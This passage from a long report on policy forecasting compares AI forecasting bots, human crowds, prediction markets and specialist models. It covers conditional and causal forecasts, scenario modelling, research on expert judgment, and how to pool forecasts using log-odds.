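It is not yet known whether AI will clearly outperform trained human forecasters. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that it won't meaningfully outperform them on geopolitical events, because much of what happens is due to chance and trained people are already near the limit of accuracy. De Neufville thinks the systems still have room to improve, since some of their failures are basic, such as being unable to read certain web pages. The bots' gain between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from noise (p = 0.784), which is consistent with either view.

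### Whether many AI systems make a crowd

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), co-written by Tetlock, compared the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions with the forecasts of 925 people in a Metaculus tournament. It found no detectable difference in accuracy, but with so few questions the study could have detected only a large one. The paper still popularised the idea that forecasts from several language models could be combined like those of a human crowd.

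In Metaculus's results, combining bots improved forecasts only up to a point. In spring 2026 the best single bot scored 4.5 points below the professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below, and larger teams did worse. In summer, Wilson reports, all 274 bots together scored 12.08 points below the professionals, while the ten best scored 0.26 below.

The correlation formula from the section on combining forecasts suggests why. Suppose ten good bots each have a typical error of 10 and the other 264 have a typical error of 14. If all their errors were unrelated, adding the 264 weaker bots to the ten would cut the combined error from 3.2 to 0.8. If every pair's errors had a correlation of 0.6, adding them would raise the combined error from 8.0 to 10.7, which is worse than one good bot. Metaculus's result looks like the correlated case, although it uses medians, which don't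 follow the formula exactly. The weaker bots might also share a bias, such as leaning towards yes, which averaging wouldn't remove.

Direct comparisons of language models also find correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On four-option questions, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. These tests measured knowledge and reasoning rather than forecasting, so the 60% can't be used directly in the formula.

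Forecasting bots may also make the same mistakes because many use the same model. In Metaculus's spring survey, the ten best-placed respondents with their own bots all used a recent OpenAI model, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Many bots also get their news from the same search service. Running one model five times and combining the answers reduces random variation but doesn't correct errors the model makes consistently. In Metaculus's small trials, telling the model to answer as five different characters improved forecasts little or not at all. Some developers add a model from another company because it makes different errors, much as a less accurate forecaster can improve a human crowd.

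Agreement between vendors' AI forecasts gives officials little extra evidence if their systems rely on similar models and the same articles. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports two companies' forecasts of whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance and Preseen's gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster's answer of 5–10% was probably a more useful check than the second system's forecast.

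### Cost, speed and the number of questions

The FutureSearch forecast took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. According to Astral Codex Ten, a team of human superforecasters would need weeks and tens of thousands of dollars. The 15 best tournament bots in autumn 2025 cost about $1.40 a question.

At those prices an official can ask far more questions than the volunteers in the UK Covid tournament were willing to answer. Forecasting cases one to four weeks ahead in each of Virginia's 133 counties and independent cities would take 532 AI forecasts a week and cost about $750 at the tournament bots' rate. The department could check within a month whether those forecasts were any better than "no change" or the university's model.

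The speed of AI forecasters helps most when news arrives. An AI forecaster can repeat the whole process every morning, which costs about $2,900 a year for a question that takes $8 per run. It can also read material that human forecasters would skip. For one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's system worked through Ethiopian election results published as PDFs in Amharic.

Someone still needs to read the reasoning behind AI forecasts, however easy they are to produce. Developers report bots that mistook units, or treated an open question as settled and answered with near certainty. de Neufville adds that AI systems are sometimes too sure of their reasoning and sometimes misapply the rules of probability. A human reviewer can catch many of these errors in a minute, but can't do this for 532 forecasts a week, so the official has to choose which ones to review.

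A forecaster's skill is also easier to measure over many questions. The spring tournament scored bots on 297 questions in little over three months, while a forecaster of presidential elections would need more than a thousand years to build up as many results. The bots' record applies only to questions like those in the tournament, though, and the 7% forecast for respiratory infections cannot be scored until 2040.

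## The effects of a policy not yet adopted

A health minister deciding whether to pay for better ventilation in schools needs to know how much the spending would change the chance that respiratory infections will halve by 2040, not only that the chance is 7%. That is a causal forecast, an estimate of the difference an action would make to an outcome. Tournaments mostly score plain forecasts, which give the chance that something will happen without assuming any particular government action. Causal forecasts are harder to check against events, because nobody sees what would have happened if the government had made the other choice.

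### When a conditional forecast misleads

A conditional forecast states the probability of an outcome given that some other event happens, so it can look like a substitute for an estimate of a policy's effect. Suppose governments sometimes subsidise wages to prevent a recession, and records cover a combined 1,000 years across many countries.

| Economy at the start of the year | Wage subsidy | Years | Recessions | Share |
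|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes | 140 | 56 | 40% |
| Weak | No | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Healthy | Yes | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Healthy | No | 720 | 72 | 10% |

The subsidy lowered the risk of recession in both weak and healthy economies. Recessions were still more common after years with a subsidy (60 of 220, or 27%) than after years without one (102 of 780, or 13%), because governments mostly adopted it when a recession was already likely. If every government had used it every year, recessions would have followed 12% of years, and if none had, 18%.

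Scoring doesn't fix this. If the question is whether a recession will follow once a government adopts the subsidy, a forecaster who answers 27% has an expected Brier score of 0.20, while one who answers 12% has a worse expected score of 0.22. A tournament would reward the forecaster whose answer could lead a finance minister to reject a useful policy.

In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused event doing more than $1 billion in damage. The model forecast 62% if US legislation paused the training of the most advanced AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. In explaining the gap, it gave a pause a 1.5% chance and wrote that only a severe shock could bring one about, so a world with a pause was probably one where something had already gone badly wrong.

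One remedy is to compare similar cases, as the table does by separating weak economies from healthy ones. Alexander reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute see a causal forecast as a combination of many conditional ones. Ten yes-or-no background conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but manageable for an AI forecaster. No study has tested how well this works. The forecaster also has to think of the right conditions and leave out anything the policy itself changes. For example, holding constant the level of business confidence after the subsidy began would hide part of the subsidy's benefit.

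FutureSearch tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising the decision-maker in person and to forecast the outcome under each option. It says this works only when a single decision-maker supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. The company sells the method and judges it by reading the AI's reasoning, which is much weaker evidence than scoring its forecasts.

### Running a model under different policies

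Specialists can estimate a policy's effect more directly with a structural model, which represents the steps by which the policy works, so a modeller can change the policy and nothing else. For example, an epidemic model can simulate the same winter with and without a booster campaign. Nothing in the model makes a campaign more likely in a bad winter, so the difference between the two runs is an estimate of the campaign's effect. That estimate is only as good as the assumptions about how well boosters work and how people behave.

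The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022 (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*). In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths 3 to 12 months ahead. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two versions of one assumption, such as whether children could be vaccinated, with two versions of another, such as how fast a variant spread. Two rounds directly informed the US decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide age range from September 2022.

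The scenarios' assumptions often failed. In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant they hadn't anticipated took over, on average 22 weeks into the projection. To judge the models fairly, Howerton and colleagues dropped the weeks after such a takeover and kept only the scenarios closest to what had happened, which left 31% of the original material. On that material, the hub's ensemble had 39% to 58% less error than a forecast of no change, depending on the outcome. Its 95% ranges contained the true value about 79% of the time, compared with about 41% for a typical single model, but it predicted only 24% of the increases. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the closest scenarios afterwards makes the hub look slightly better than it was.

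Realistic assumptions did not guarantee good projections. The hub's range for how easily Delta spread was about right, but its two Delta rounds had the worst errors of the period. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded faster than expected and that people relaxed during the quiet early summer.

Projections can also look right by accident. Suppose a model projects 10,000 hospital admissions if 80% of older people get a vaccine. Only 70% do, and 10,000 people are admitted. The projection looks perfect, but with 80% vaccinated there would have been 8,000 admissions, so the model was 2,000 too high. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, separate errors in the model from errors in the scenario's assumptions. They recommend the 2023 evaluation's method of scoring only the scenarios closest to reality as a last resort.

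They prefer to estimate what would have happened in the other scenarios, for example by comparing admissions across states with different vaccination rates. States that vaccinate more people may differ in other ways too, so the problem with the wage subsidy applies here as well. Alternatively, they suggest rerunning the models with the vaccination rates that actually occurred and studying how the errors vary between places. This works only if modellers ignore what they have learned since.

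The 2023 evaluation did not test the projected difference between scenarios with and without an intervention, on which the booster decision depended. That difference could be more accurate than the individual projections. If a model overstates admissions by 2,000 both with and without boosters, the errors cancel when an official subtracts one projection from the other. But if it overstates them only without boosters, the campaign will appear to prevent 2,000 more admissions than it would.

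### Asking people to predict experiments

Researchers can ask generalists directly for a policy's effect and score their answers against the results of randomised experiments. In these experiments, chance decides who gets the treatment, so a factor such as a weak economy cannot cause both the treatment and the outcome.

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at an online task under 15 kinds of motivation, such as payment or comparison with others. Nearly 10,000 people had done the task. The average of the experts' forecasts missed by 5% of the typical score, while a single expert missed by 8%. The average beat 96% of the individuals, and averaging five experts' forecasts achieved much of the improvement. Experts who were more cited, more senior or had published on the topic were not more accurate.

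Laypeople recruited online were much less accurate than the experts about how much effort each treatment would produce, but their combined ranking of the treatments from best to worst had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, against 0.83 for the experts. An official choosing between four versions of a tax reminder could therefore ask a crowd of laypeople. An official deciding whether the best version is worth its cost needs to know the size of its effect, and should ask experts or give the crowd some known results to calibrate against.

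Experts are often too optimistic about real programmes. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects and found that people overestimated effects on average and that expertise in the field did not help. In a field trial described in Marginal Revolution's *Follow the science?* (2023), forecasters who learned that a pilot had found no effect were as optimistic as those who did not. Self-described experts in the area were least swayed by the pilot result.

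Language models have predicted study results about as well as groups of people have. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 answer as a sample of Americans might in each version of a survey experiment, then compared its answers between versions. Across 70 experiments, its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, including for studies published after its training, but it overestimated the size of the effects. In *Can large language models help predict results*, by Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), GPT-4's forecasts for one large behavioural study had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 experts.

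Surveys are easier to predict than behaviour. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), the models reached 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments but did worse on those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Many of the experiments came from well-known papers, which may have been in the models' training data.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, uses only results released after each model's training ended, so the models could not have seen them in training. The models read the researchers' plans for a trial and forecast its effects without searching the web. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had 47% less squared error than always predicting no effect, and 39% less than predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is less than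 one point on a school test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For all but the oldest model, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time.

Vivalt cautions that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast. The test also had no human forecasters, so it doesn't show whether an official would do better with the AI or with a panel of economists. And a trial's result can differ from a policy's effect. Giving cash to 500 families in a trial won't raise local rents, but giving it to every family in a city might. So accuracy in forecasting trials doesn't show how well a forecaster would predict the effects of a citywide policy.

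### AI forecasters and "what if" questions

The best AI systems now match top humans on plain questions, but that accuracy may not carry over to conditional ones. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems from about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they misunderstood what a condition meant. In November 2026, the experts Alexander spoke to still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they were preparing a better test.

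The institute has also used a strategy game, where both branches of a decision can be played out. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models a report on a game of Freeciv, in which computer players build rival civilisations, and asked what would happen later. The researchers then copied the saved game, changed one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and let the altered game continue. Nine models forecast the altered games better when told about the change, though the gains were small.

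Claude Opus 4.5 did much worse. When it was told that a civilisation had become a republic, its Brier score rose from 0.169 to 0.360, which is worse than answering 50% to every question. With an "if" clause that changed nothing, the score was 0.165, so the content of the change made its forecasts worse. Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations, and a game with fixed rules and simple computer opponents is very different from a tax reform, but the game does allow a causal forecast to be checked against a right answer.

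Small errors matter more in causal forecasts because a policy's estimated effect is the difference between two forecasts. If an AI forecaster is typically 5 points off with a policy and 5 points off without it, and the errors are unrelated, the difference will be about 7 points off. That is more than the wage subsidy's 6-point benefit. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) explains that AI forecasters usually answer related questions separately and often contradict themselves. In its example, a system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which is impossible because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. An official who wants to estimate an effect should ask about both options together and repeat the question several times.

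### Reasons that others can contest

An accurate forecast may still be no use to an official who has to defend a decision to a court, a legislature or the people it makes worse off. These audiences will ask what the forecast is based on and whether a different assumption would change it.

Structural models do best at estimating the effects of a policy not yet adopted. Florida's reviewers could object to RMS's choice of scientists without waiting for hurricanes, and anyone with a model's code can rerun it using their own assumptions. Checking assumptions isn't always easy, though. In one round, some of the Scenario Hub's models gave very different projections after slight changes in how they assumed immunity would fade.

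Forecasters can explain their own numbers, but the median forecast from a crowd of 46 may not reflect any one person's reasoning. Taking part in the forecasting can still help officials think. Harford argues that scenario exercises are valuable partly because they bring experts and decision-makers together, a benefit officials lose if they only buy the forecast.

AI forecasters give a full written argument with every forecast. FutureSearch's example shows why this is useful, since nobody could have known from "62%" alone that the model was describing a shock. But Harford also notes that language models, like experts, are good at justifying themselves plausibly. A critic should therefore change a fact in the question and check whether the forecast changes as the argument implies.

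### Manipulation

Once a government acts on forecasts, people will pay to influence them. Markets that take bets conditional on a policy are especially vulnerable to this because, as Alexander mentions, they refund everyone if the policy isn't adopted. Suppose a market asks whether unemployment will rise if a new tax passes. Opponents of the tax can buy "yes" until the high price persuades the government to drop it, and then get their money back. Traders who bet against them also just get refunds, so they have little reason to correct the price. A prediction poll has no refunds to exploit, but an interested group could sign up many forecasters to sway it.

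AI forecasters can pass on a manipulated price. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 submitted exactly the market price it was shown on 26 of 122 questions. An official who checked a manipulated price against a forecast copied from it would think that two sources agreed. Harford also worries that some of the world's most powerful companies control these systems, which matters most when the question is how to regulate them.

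The most likely way to bias a model's result is to choose the modellers or the assumptions. The Scenario Hub made this harder by inviting any team to take part and agreeing on the scenarios before the teams ran their models.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A plain forecast can influence policy in a way that makes the forecast wrong. Suppose hospitals have a 60% chance of running out of beds if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it restricts gatherings, and forecasters think there is an 80% chance that it will restrict them. Their plain forecast should then be 20%. If ministers read that as a low risk and do nothing, the chance becomes 60%. If they restrict gatherings and hospitals do not run out of beds, critics may say that the danger was exaggerated.

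Scenarios specify the policy they assume, so a forecast of "60% without restrictions" remains valid whatever ministers decide. Crowds and AI forecasters can also forecast outcomes with and without a policy, though crowds run short of volunteers as the number of policy options grows.

AI forecasters may have particular trouble predicting when a government will act. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) showed language models the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics that public-health measures later brought under control. The more capable models made worse forecasts because they projected the growth further and put their high estimates far above what happened. When growth was steady instead of accelerating, the more capable models did better. Naming the country and date reversed the pattern on real Covid data, but naming the subject didn't help with hyperinflation.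 Forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, then followed the trend to a figure about seven million times too high.

### What governments use

The best-documented government use of "what if" forecasts involves models. Early in the pandemic, US health departments had to improvise partnerships with universities. The CDC then set up a forecasting centre and a national network of modellers (*Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*). In a survey cited by *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, 45 of 50 US states and territories said predictive modelling would help them make decisions in the next emergency. Britain's Government Office for Science has published five scenarios for AI up to 2030 that departments can use to test their policies (Global Government Forum, *UK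 government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026).

Government crowd forecasting has mostly dealt with questions about what will happen. Britain has run Cosmic Bazaar, an internal forecasting platform for officials, since 2020. In the United States, the RAND Forecasting Initiative collects forecasts from the public. One of its 2025 questions was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September. A good forecast would help a foreign ministry decide how closely to watch the border, but it would not show whether an offer to mediate would reduce the fighting.

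FutureSearch's case study of AI forecasters is about grantmaking, which almost by definition meets the four conditions FutureSearch sets. One funder decides within the current funding round, with the application in hand, and doesn't get the money back. By contrast, a cabinet decision on a wage subsidy involves many people, and the next cabinet can reverse it.

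## Which features of a question favour which approach

An official choosing between a crowd and a model rarely has a record of both on the question at hand. But some features of a question can be seen before anyone forecasts it, and evidence from politics, epidemics, elections and natural catastrophes suggests which source each feature favours. Psychologists had already identified two of the most important features while debating when to trust a professional's intuition.

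### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders who make good decisions under pressure. After comparing their views for several years, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on most of the issues. Experts develop reliable judgment when clues in their field dependably precede certain outcomes and when they have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

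Some nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests do, because there are early signs and the nurses have seen many sick infants. A stock trader has no such signs to learn, because if public information showed how a share would do, the price would already reflect it. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so infected them.

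An expert's confidence is a poor guide to skill, because people can't reliably tell a skilled intuition from a guess. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". The written intelligence reports that Mandel and Barnes examined were underconfident, perhaps because analysts write them slowly and colleagues check them.

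Kahneman and Klein overstate how unpredictable long-term political events are, treating them as almost entirely so. They cite Tetlock's experts as having done no better than untrained newspaper readers, but Tetlock had no such comparison group. The Good Judgment Project later found lasting skill on political questions that closed within about a year. Their view is more plausible for forecasts many years ahead.

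Researchers had long disagreed about how well experts perform, partly because they studied different kinds of experts. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, points out that decision researchers, who found experts flawed, had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, while cognitive scientists, who found them impressive, had studied fields such as physics. Shanteau's review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts.

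Experts did well when they judged things that did not change, saw similar cases repeatedly, got feedback, and could break a problem into parts and analyse it objectively, often with tools. They did badly when they judged human behaviour, when each case was unique, and when they disagreed with one another about what they were observing.

Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists of good and poor expert judges, because one profession can include tasks that experts do well and tasks they do badly. Auditors may be good at judging unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that weather forecasters' accuracy differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. An official should therefore consider the type of question before the forecaster's job title. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in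 Decision Making*, warn against identifying experts by reputation or credentials instead of by performance.

### Simple formulas

When the clues are weak, a simple formula often beats an expert who has the same information. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing the two, mostly with clinical psychologists as the experts, and the formula did better in almost every one. According to Kahneman and Klein, a 2000 review of 136 such studies found the formula better in 63, the clinicians better in 8, and no difference in 65.

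Most of the formula's advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians decide from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and built a formula to imitate each clinician. On new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas used no information that the clinicians lacked, but they always gave the same answer for the same scores.

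Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that a formula doesn't need carefully chosen weights. Dawes put the relevant variables on a common scale, reversed any that lowered the predicted outcome, and added them up. These equal-weight formulas generally predicted outcomes at least as well as experts did. For a ceasefire, a forecaster might give one point each for foreign monitors, an earlier truce that held and a clear front line, then look up how often truces with the same score have lasted.

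These studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, compared formulas with clinicians' judgments rather than with the combined forecast of many people, so they don't show that a formula beats a crowd. Kahneman and Klein add that a formula needs the right variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. These requirements also help identify which questions suit a specialist model.

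### Mechanism, feedback and base rates

A question favours the specialist model if it has a tested mechanism, meaning that researchers understand the steps that produce the outcome and have checked forecasts based on those steps against later events. The model can then calculate consequences that nobody can see yet, such as the deaths that will follow this week's cases. Testing is essential because understanding the steps does not guarantee accurate forecasts. Epidemic modellers knew how diseases spread, but nine of the 26 individual models in the main study of Covid deaths failed to beat a forecast of no change.

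In at least one case, a crowd has beaten a well-tested specialist model. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) studied five years of Kalshi prices for seven American cities. After an hour of trading, the market's forecast had about 10% less error than the National Blend of Models, the most accurate single public forecast, and it did better in six of the seven cities. The public forecast also moved towards the market four times as far as the market moved towards it, which suggests that traders had the information first.

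Traders can read every public forecast, however, and some may run their own weather models. Kalshi's temperature price therefore probably combines specialists' forecasts, so it is better evidence for combining forecasts than for relying on generalists. The flu market ranked below most individual models, so a betting market does not always forecast better than a single model.

With quick feedback, forecasters learn the results of many similar questions within days or weeks. This favours specialist models because modellers can use each result to correct them, as the European weather centre did with its storm intensities. It also helps crowds, since organisers can find out who forecasts well. If the ranking of models changes every season, as it has with flu, modellers can't yet tell from the feedback which specialist model is reliable.

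A question with enough similar past cases to give a usable base rate favours a simple count or formula, and leaves less for a crowd or a complex model to add. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a 2010 study in which prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models on sports, and 6% less on films' box office takings. The film model used little more than the number of screens and the volume of Google searches.

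Sport may understate how much judgment can add, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games close. In the same source's figures, sports markets improved on the base rate by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professionals improved on it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. The base rate is also less trustworthy when the present case differs from past ones in a way that plainly matters, such as when both governments that agreed a truce have just lost power.

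Forecasts of slow-moving subjects may be useful even decades ahead. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) argues that it is far-fetched to expect anyone to name the US president 25 years ahead, but less so to expect them to forecast national borders, the spread of nuclear weapons or countries' income rankings. A test of such forecasts has to be hard enough, though, since nobody needed special knowledge to see that North Korea was a greater proliferation risk than Iceland.

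### Who holds the evidence

Scattered public evidence favours aggregating generalist forecasts, because each forecaster may find different facts and their mistakes partly cancel. Such evidence includes speeches, local news and troop withdrawals reported in several languages, which no single person or data set covers in full. The advantage disappears if everyone has read the same few sources, as with US election polls. An official can check this by reading the forecasters' reasons and counting how many different facts they cite.

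Domain experts have an advantage when a question depends on secret facts they have access to or on technical evidence that only trained people can interpret. American officials had such secret information before Russia invaded Ukraine. The clearest case for technical evidence is Covid's fatality rate, which British experts estimated far better than laypeople in April 2020.

Markets sometimes reveal private evidence, but usually too late for an official to use. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) describes a spike in bets on war an hour before the American strikes began. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports that Norwegian officials investigated a surge in bets on María Corina Machado that came hours before she received the Nobel Peace Prize.

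Access to classified information should carry less weight in choosing a forecaster if it hasn't improved past forecasts. It gave intelligence analysts' classified prediction market no clear advantage over the Good Judgment Project's market.

### Changing trends, rare extremes and actions

Base rates and statistical models assume that the future resembles the past, so they are less reliable when the process that produced the past data changes, for example because a new variant has arrived. The better forecasts then come from whoever can see the cause of the change, whether generalists or specialists. Virginia's modellers saw Delta's share of cases rising before the total rose, while the German and Polish forecasters probably knew about a lockdown before it affected the case counts.

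Forecasters who predict a change should be able to name its cause and the data that would show it. Otherwise they may be reacting to a couple of unusual years, as RMS's clients had reason to suspect after the 2005 hurricanes. Specialists can miss changes too. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose steel frame has lost its heat shielding, a situation they have had no chance to learn. Kahneman and Klein think real experts often notice when something is unfamiliar, even if they don't know what will happen next.

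Rare extremes, events so uncommon that no forecaster has a track record on them, favour the specialist model, but only because reviewers can inspect its parts. No one has shown that its final number is right. Crowds have little to go on and may overreact to news. After a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%, Scientific American reports. The price later fell to 5%, which may still have been too high because traders gain little by correcting the price of a long shot.

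Questions about what difference a policy would make favour a structural model, which can isolate the policy's effect. The case for a model is weaker if researchers have already run randomised trials of similar policies, because pooled forecasts from people and from AI systems have predicted trial results fairly well.

### A million resolved contracts

The largest test of crowds so far seems to be evidence against weighing all these features. *The knowability of the future*, published in PNAS in 2026 by Michael Gilead's group at Tel Aviv University, covers 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts span ten years, twelve subjects and periods from hours to years, and overall they were very well calibrated.

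*Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that the forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate later mainly because participants got better at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't. So on a question that stays open for 100 days, the probability on day 25 is about as trustworthy as the one on day 90, but likely to be closer to 50%.

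The crowds overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. One possible reason is that questions about conflict are usually about whether something dramatic will happen, and traders tend to overprice unlikely events. An official who knows the size of such a bias can correct for it, as with Cara's overconfident forecasts.

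The preprint concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published summary, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), is more careful. It mentions the biases "in highly consequential areas" and says that the platforms don't provide certainty about individual events.

Specialists could still beat the crowds in the calibration study, although the economist Tabarrok comments on its result, "Can't beat that." The study compared the crowds' forecasts with outcomes, not with specialists' forecasts on the same questions. Ann's forecast of 50% for every health district was also perfectly calibrated, but Ben's was much more useful. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker 2026) objects to calibration as a standard for the same reason.

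Decker therefore compared market prices with other forecasts. The markets consistently beat all of them except bookmakers' odds, and they also beat the VIEWS model's forecasts of deaths in armed conflict. That comparison matters more for policy than the calibration result, but the prices may have reflected later news than the model's forecasts did. Decker also acknowledges that people without a market might have used different forecasts.

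Decker also tested whether more money makes markets more accurate. When traders win a bet, they tend to put the winnings into subjects they already bet on, which gives some markets more money for reasons unrelated to how hard the question is. In the short run, the extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy. A government probably couldn't improve a forecast just by adding money to a market shortly before a decision.

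### Three questions

Flu admissions in four weeks, a ceasefire and an extreme storm loss differ on almost every feature.

| Feature | Flu admissions in four weeks | A ceasefire that lasts six months | A 1-in-200-year storm loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested mechanism | Yes | No | For wind and damage, but not for how often such storms occur |
| Quick feedback | Weekly | After six months, with few similar cases | None within a career |
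| Usable base rate | Past seasons | Past truces, though they differ | Too few storms since 1900 |
| Scattered public evidence | Little | A great deal | Little |
| Private or technical evidence | Technical, mostly published | Leaders' intentions and troop movements | Technical, partly owned by vendors |
| Changing trend | Possible with a new strain | Possible at any time | Possible as seas warm |
| Rare extreme | No | No | Yes |
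| Action whose effect is asked about | Only if the question compares policies | Only if the question is whether monitors would help | Only if the question is about building rules |

For flu admissions, officials should rely almost entirely on the ensemble of models, because the 2025–26 market did not improve its forecasts. Crowd forecasts are still worth checking because they may reflect news that the models don't include, such as a strain or a school closure.

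For the ceasefire, the official should start with a base rate and then rely mostly on a crowd. Suppose that 40 of 100 comparable truces lasted six months. If truces break down at a steady rate, about 63 of the 100 were still in force after three months, so a truce that has lasted three months has a 63% chance (40 of 63) of lasting another three. The forecast should therefore rise from 40% to 63% over those three months, even without other news. Analysts who can see armoured units moving back to the front should override both the base rate and the crowd.

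For the storm loss, the official should use several vendors' models and give the crowd's forecast no weight. The result is a rough range, and the official's time is better spent questioning the storm frequencies than finding another forecaster.

### Combining a specialist and a crowd

Many questions fall between these cases, and then the official can pool the two forecasts. One common method takes a weighted average of the logarithms of their odds:

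pooled log-odds = w × specialist's log-odds + (1 − w) × crowd's log-odds

Suppose a health department wants to know the chance that Covid cases will double within a month. Its modellers estimate 10% and a crowd estimates 30%. The modellers' odds are 1 to 9, with a natural logarithm of −2.20, and the crowd's are 3 to 7, with a logarithm of −0.85. A weighted average of these logarithms, with 0.7 on the modellers and 0.3 on the crowd, is about −1.79, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 6, or a probability of about 14%. Equal weights give about 18%.

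Plain averages of the probabilities would give 16% and 20%, so the method hardly matters here, but it matters a lot for rare events. If one source gives 0.1% and the other 10%, a plain average is about 5%, while equal weights in log-odds give about 1%. Log-odds pooling gives an extreme forecast more influence, which helps if the forecaster has good information and hurts if they are overconfident. A forecast of exactly 0% would bring the pooled figure to 0% however small its weight, so the official should set a minimum probability before pooling.

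Either method also gives an answer between the two forecasts. This is wrong if each side has seen evidence that the other hasn't, which is the same problem that extremizing corrects in averages. If cases double in 40% of comparable months and the two sides lowered their forecasts from that base rate for separate reasons, the combined forecast should be about 7%, lower than either one. If the base rate were 5%, the same two forecasts should combine to about 48%, higher than either.

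The official should set the weight by collecting past questions that both sources answered, averaging the two forecasts in log odds with weights from 0 to 1, and keeping the weight that would have given the best Brier score. Suppose there are 20 such questions about whether cases would double, and each time the modellers gave 10% and the crowd 30%. The best weight on the modellers is 1 if cases doubled in two of the 20, 0.66 if they doubled in three, and 0.40 if they doubled in four.

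Twenty questions are too few to determine the weight. If the true chance of cases doubling is 15%, there is about a 40% chance that they will double on two or fewer of the 20 questions, which would suggest ignoring the crowd, and a 7% chance that they will double on six or more, which would suggest ignoring the modellers. As with weighting individual forecasters, it is safer to start from equal weights and move only part of the way towards the weight that fits the record, going further as results accumulate.

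The track records used to weight crowds against models should come from the same kind of question as the one being forecast. Crowds have matched models on Covid cases, but that is weak evidence of how much weight they deserve on hospital admissions. If crowds and models have no shared record, the official can set a starting weight from the features of the question and write down the reasons.

Sometimes dividing a question between a model and a crowd works better than averaging their answers. In the earlier example of hospital beds, an epidemic model could estimate the chance of a shortage with and without restrictions on gatherings, while a crowd could estimate the chance that ministers would impose them, which epidemic models can't forecast well. Ministers are more likely to act when the epidemic looks bad, so the modellers should make both estimates for the conditions in which restrictions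 are plausible.

### When to investigate a disagreement

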